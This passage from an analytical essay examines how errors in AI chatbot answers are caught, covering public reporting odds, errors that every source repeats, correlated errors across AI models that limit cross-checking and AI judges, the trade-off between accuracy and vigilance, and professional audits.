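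Experiments provide less evidence about *s* and *n* separately. They usually record a person's final answer, which doesn't show whether the page lacked the right information or the reader missed it.

There is no good public figure for *r*. Companies know how many people press their feedback buttons, but not how many notice an error and say nothing. They could estimate *N* from their records, which outsiders can't see.

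The model also leaves out mistaken reports. Yazan and colleagues found that people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong. Some complaints will therefore be about correct answers.

### When every source repeats the error

The calculation assumes that each person's check fails independently of the others. But if a hundred people look up the date of the Ostrey bridge on the same web page and the page has the wrong date, all of their checks fail.

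An average value of *s* can hide this. If *s* is 0.5 because, for every error, half of the checks reach a page with the right answer, somebody among a million viewers will almost certainly report each error. If *s* is 0.5 because all checks succeed for half of the errors and none succeed for the other half, the average number of reports per error is still 250, but half of the errors get about 500 reports and the others get none.

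Let *q* be the share of errors that every source within reach repeats. The chance of a report is then

(1 − *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*],

where *p* now applies only to the other errors. However many people check, this can't exceed 1 − *q*. If *q* is 0.3, people who rely on those sources will miss at least 30% of errors. Only someone with other knowledge, such as a cancer dietitian, can catch the rest.

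Circular sourcing raises *q*, and the simulation by Yu and colleagues suggests that it can do so without making answers less accurate on average. Nobody seems to have measured *q* for the web. To measure it, researchers would have to collect a sample of wrong AI answers and look for the correct answers everywhere an ordinary person might check.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

Researchers have much more evidence on errors that AI models share, which matters to anyone who uses one chatbot to check another. In a 2025 study of correlated errors, Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second, compared with the 33% and 13% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random.

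The 60% applies only to questions that both chatbots get wrong. If the second chatbot correctly answers half the questions the first gets wrong, it will repeat about 30% of the first one's errors. Agreement would then raise the resident's confidence in the bridge's date from 80% to about 93%, a useful gain but a smaller one than an independent source would give her.

More accurate models share more of their errors, even when different companies built them. Kim and colleagues found this in 2025, as did *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) with a different measure. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

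The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same items. A standard formula converts *k* judges with an average correlation of *ρ* into an equivalent number of independent judges, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*). For these three, that is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Weaker models made many more errors than the strongest ones, though their errors were almost unrelated to those of the strongest. A mixed panel of 11 models contained more independent information than these three, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

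Correlations are also high on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between small models' errors on rough numerical estimates, so 30 of their estimates are worth fewer than two independent ones.

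Faulty tests probably inflate some of these figures. If the answer key is wrong, every good model will disagree with it in the same way. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of about 12,000, and traced some of the agreement to mistakes in the test. As models improve, such mistakes make up a larger share of their apparent errors, which could partly explain why better models look more alike. But they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because removing suspect questions in the study of numerical estimates changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

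Some errors are specific to one model. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied software components that models had made up for the programming language Rust. Of the fake modules, 55% were invented by more than one model, compared with only 25% of the other fake components. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), several models' error patterns correlated at 0.90, but Claude's and Gemini's correlated at only 0.12. How much a second chatbot helps therefore depends on the pair of models and the kind of question.

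### What agreement between models is worth

The best case for checking AI with AI comes from mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different companies solve each problem separately. On one set of mathematics problems, all four agreed 85% of the time, and 99.5% of those answers were correct. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, only 70% of unanimous answers were correct.

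Liu calls the share of questions on which the whole panel gives the same wrong answer the "shared-error floor". It was zero on two sets of competition problems, 3% on graduate-level science and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro. It is closely related to *q*, but *q* is a share of errors rather than of all questions. The panel's majority answer on MMLU-Pro was wrong 54.2% of the time, so all four models gave the same wrong answer in about a quarter of those cases. Someone who relied only on these models would have had no warning when that happened. The panel's low score suggests that the test was unusually hard for these models as Liu ran them, so the proportion could be quite different in everyday use.

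A majority vote can still help someone who doesn't know which model is best. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best model's 90.5%, and the researchers conclude that voting does not help. That conclusion seems too strong, since the vote beat 11 of the 15 models. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user would have needed another source to tell which one.

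A second model can help review a document. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts. One review by the model that wrote the documents and one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. The second model may have been a better reviewer, because two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. A weaker outside model offered no advantage.

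Asking the same chatbot again is a poor way to check its answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, answered each graduate-level science question 50 times. On questions where at least 80% of its answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Outside evidence can change an AI system's answer when further argument does not. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions on which all eight of a system's candidate answers agreed. On three standard tests, 13 to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Telling the system to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746 unanimous answers. Giving it documents with contrary evidence overturned 14 to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3 to 5.5% of the right ones. Because far more of the answers were right than wrong, these rates imply that the documents overturned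 roughly as many right answers as wrong ones, so someone would still have to judge the evidence.

### The reply that better models make fewer errors

The strongest reply to these worries is that a large improvement in accuracy more than makes up for people being less vigilant. If the error rate falls from 10% to 4% while the share of errors that people catch falls from 20% to 5%, uncaught errors still fall from 8% to 3.8% of answers.

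An error rate of 4% is realistic for straightforward facts. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) put 70 factual questions to 14 models and estimated that about 96% of their first answers were right. Two AI models marked the answers and could have missed errors they shared, but a manual check of 50 answers matched their marks. The models in the Colombian study did much worse when they had to write legal answers in their own words. None averaged above 0.45 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, and only about half the legal rules they cited were correct.

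AI Overviews have become more accurate but may have become harder to check. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested them for the *New York Times* with 4,326 difficult factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% of all answers to about 40%.

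Google objected that the test contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi also found support for only 67% of individual claims, compared with the 89% that Xu and colleagues found. Oumi used harder questions and checked claims only against the extracts Google had highlighted, so it would have missed support elsewhere on a page. Because both rounds used the same method, the direction of the change is more reliable than the percentages.

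The reply that accuracy has improved concerns the share of answers that are wrong, so it can fail if people ask many more questions. In the example, the number of uncaught errors rises if people ask more than about 2.1 times as many questions (8 divided by 3.8). Search Engine Land reports that Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year and calculates that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. That error estimate is too high because it assumes every search shows an AI Overview and is as hard as Oumi's questions. People who ask more questions also get more right answers, so whether they end up worse off depends on what they would have read or guessed otherwise.

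Higher stakes can have the same effect. If people who once asked about pub quizzes start asking about medicine doses, the average uncaught error may do more than 2.1 times as much harm. Total harm would then rise even if people asked no more questions than before.

The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. That alone can't reverse the result, because there would be fewer uncaught errors than before even if the public caught none. But an error can do more damage if it goes unnoticed for a year than if someone catches it within a week.

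The complaints developers get would also be less reliable. Suppose people report one in every 100,000 correct answers as an error. With a 10% error rate and the original *p* of 0.00025, a million answers produce 25 genuine reports and nine mistaken ones. With a 4% error rate and the lower *p*, they produce two or three genuine reports and about ten mistaken ones. Most complaints would be wrong, and a company would have some reason to pay them less attention.

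### Whether professional audits could replace public checking

Auditors check every answer in their sample, consult good sources and write down what they find. In the model's terms, *c* and *r* are 1, and *s* and *n* are high. But auditors see far fewer answers than the public does.

Suppose auditors examine 5,000 randomly chosen answers and recognise every fault in them. If a fault affects one answer in a thousand, they have a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. If it affects one in a million, the chance is 0.5%. Over ten billion answers, 10,000 people would see the rarer fault, and the earlier table gives a 92% chance that at least one of them reports it, or 46% after the decline in checking. Google handles more than ten billion searches a day. Audits are therefore better at finding common faults, while the public has a better chance of finding rare ones in very popular products. If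 auditors know which subjects are likely to have faults, they can improve their odds by concentrating on those, as the health charities did.

Auditors also need reference sources. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims that were circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation, before and after the charity published articles about it. Full Fact could recognise these errors because it had researched the claims. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first in a planned series of reports from the regular audit the charity has started. Regular audits would help because results go out of date whenever companies replace their models.

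Good audits take a lot of expert work. The Colombian researchers needed 1,042 questions to cover ten areas of one country's law. Reviewers edited 93% of the questions, but one question still had the answer option "thirty percent (10%)". The models wrote 11,055 free-text answers, too many for experts to mark, so AI judges scored them and the experts marked a sample.

AI judges bring back the problem of shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that a judge relying only on its own answers overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake. Auditors can reduce this problem by giving the judge answers that people have verified. Oumi's accuracy judge, for example, had a list of correct answers to compare with, but people have to keep such lists accurate.

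Audits could replace much of the public's role in reporting common faults to developers, if companies act on the results, but the person about to use an answer would still have to check it. The Ostrey resident might learn from an audit that her chatbot gets 4% of dates wrong, but she would need the county register to find out whether 1931 is wrong.
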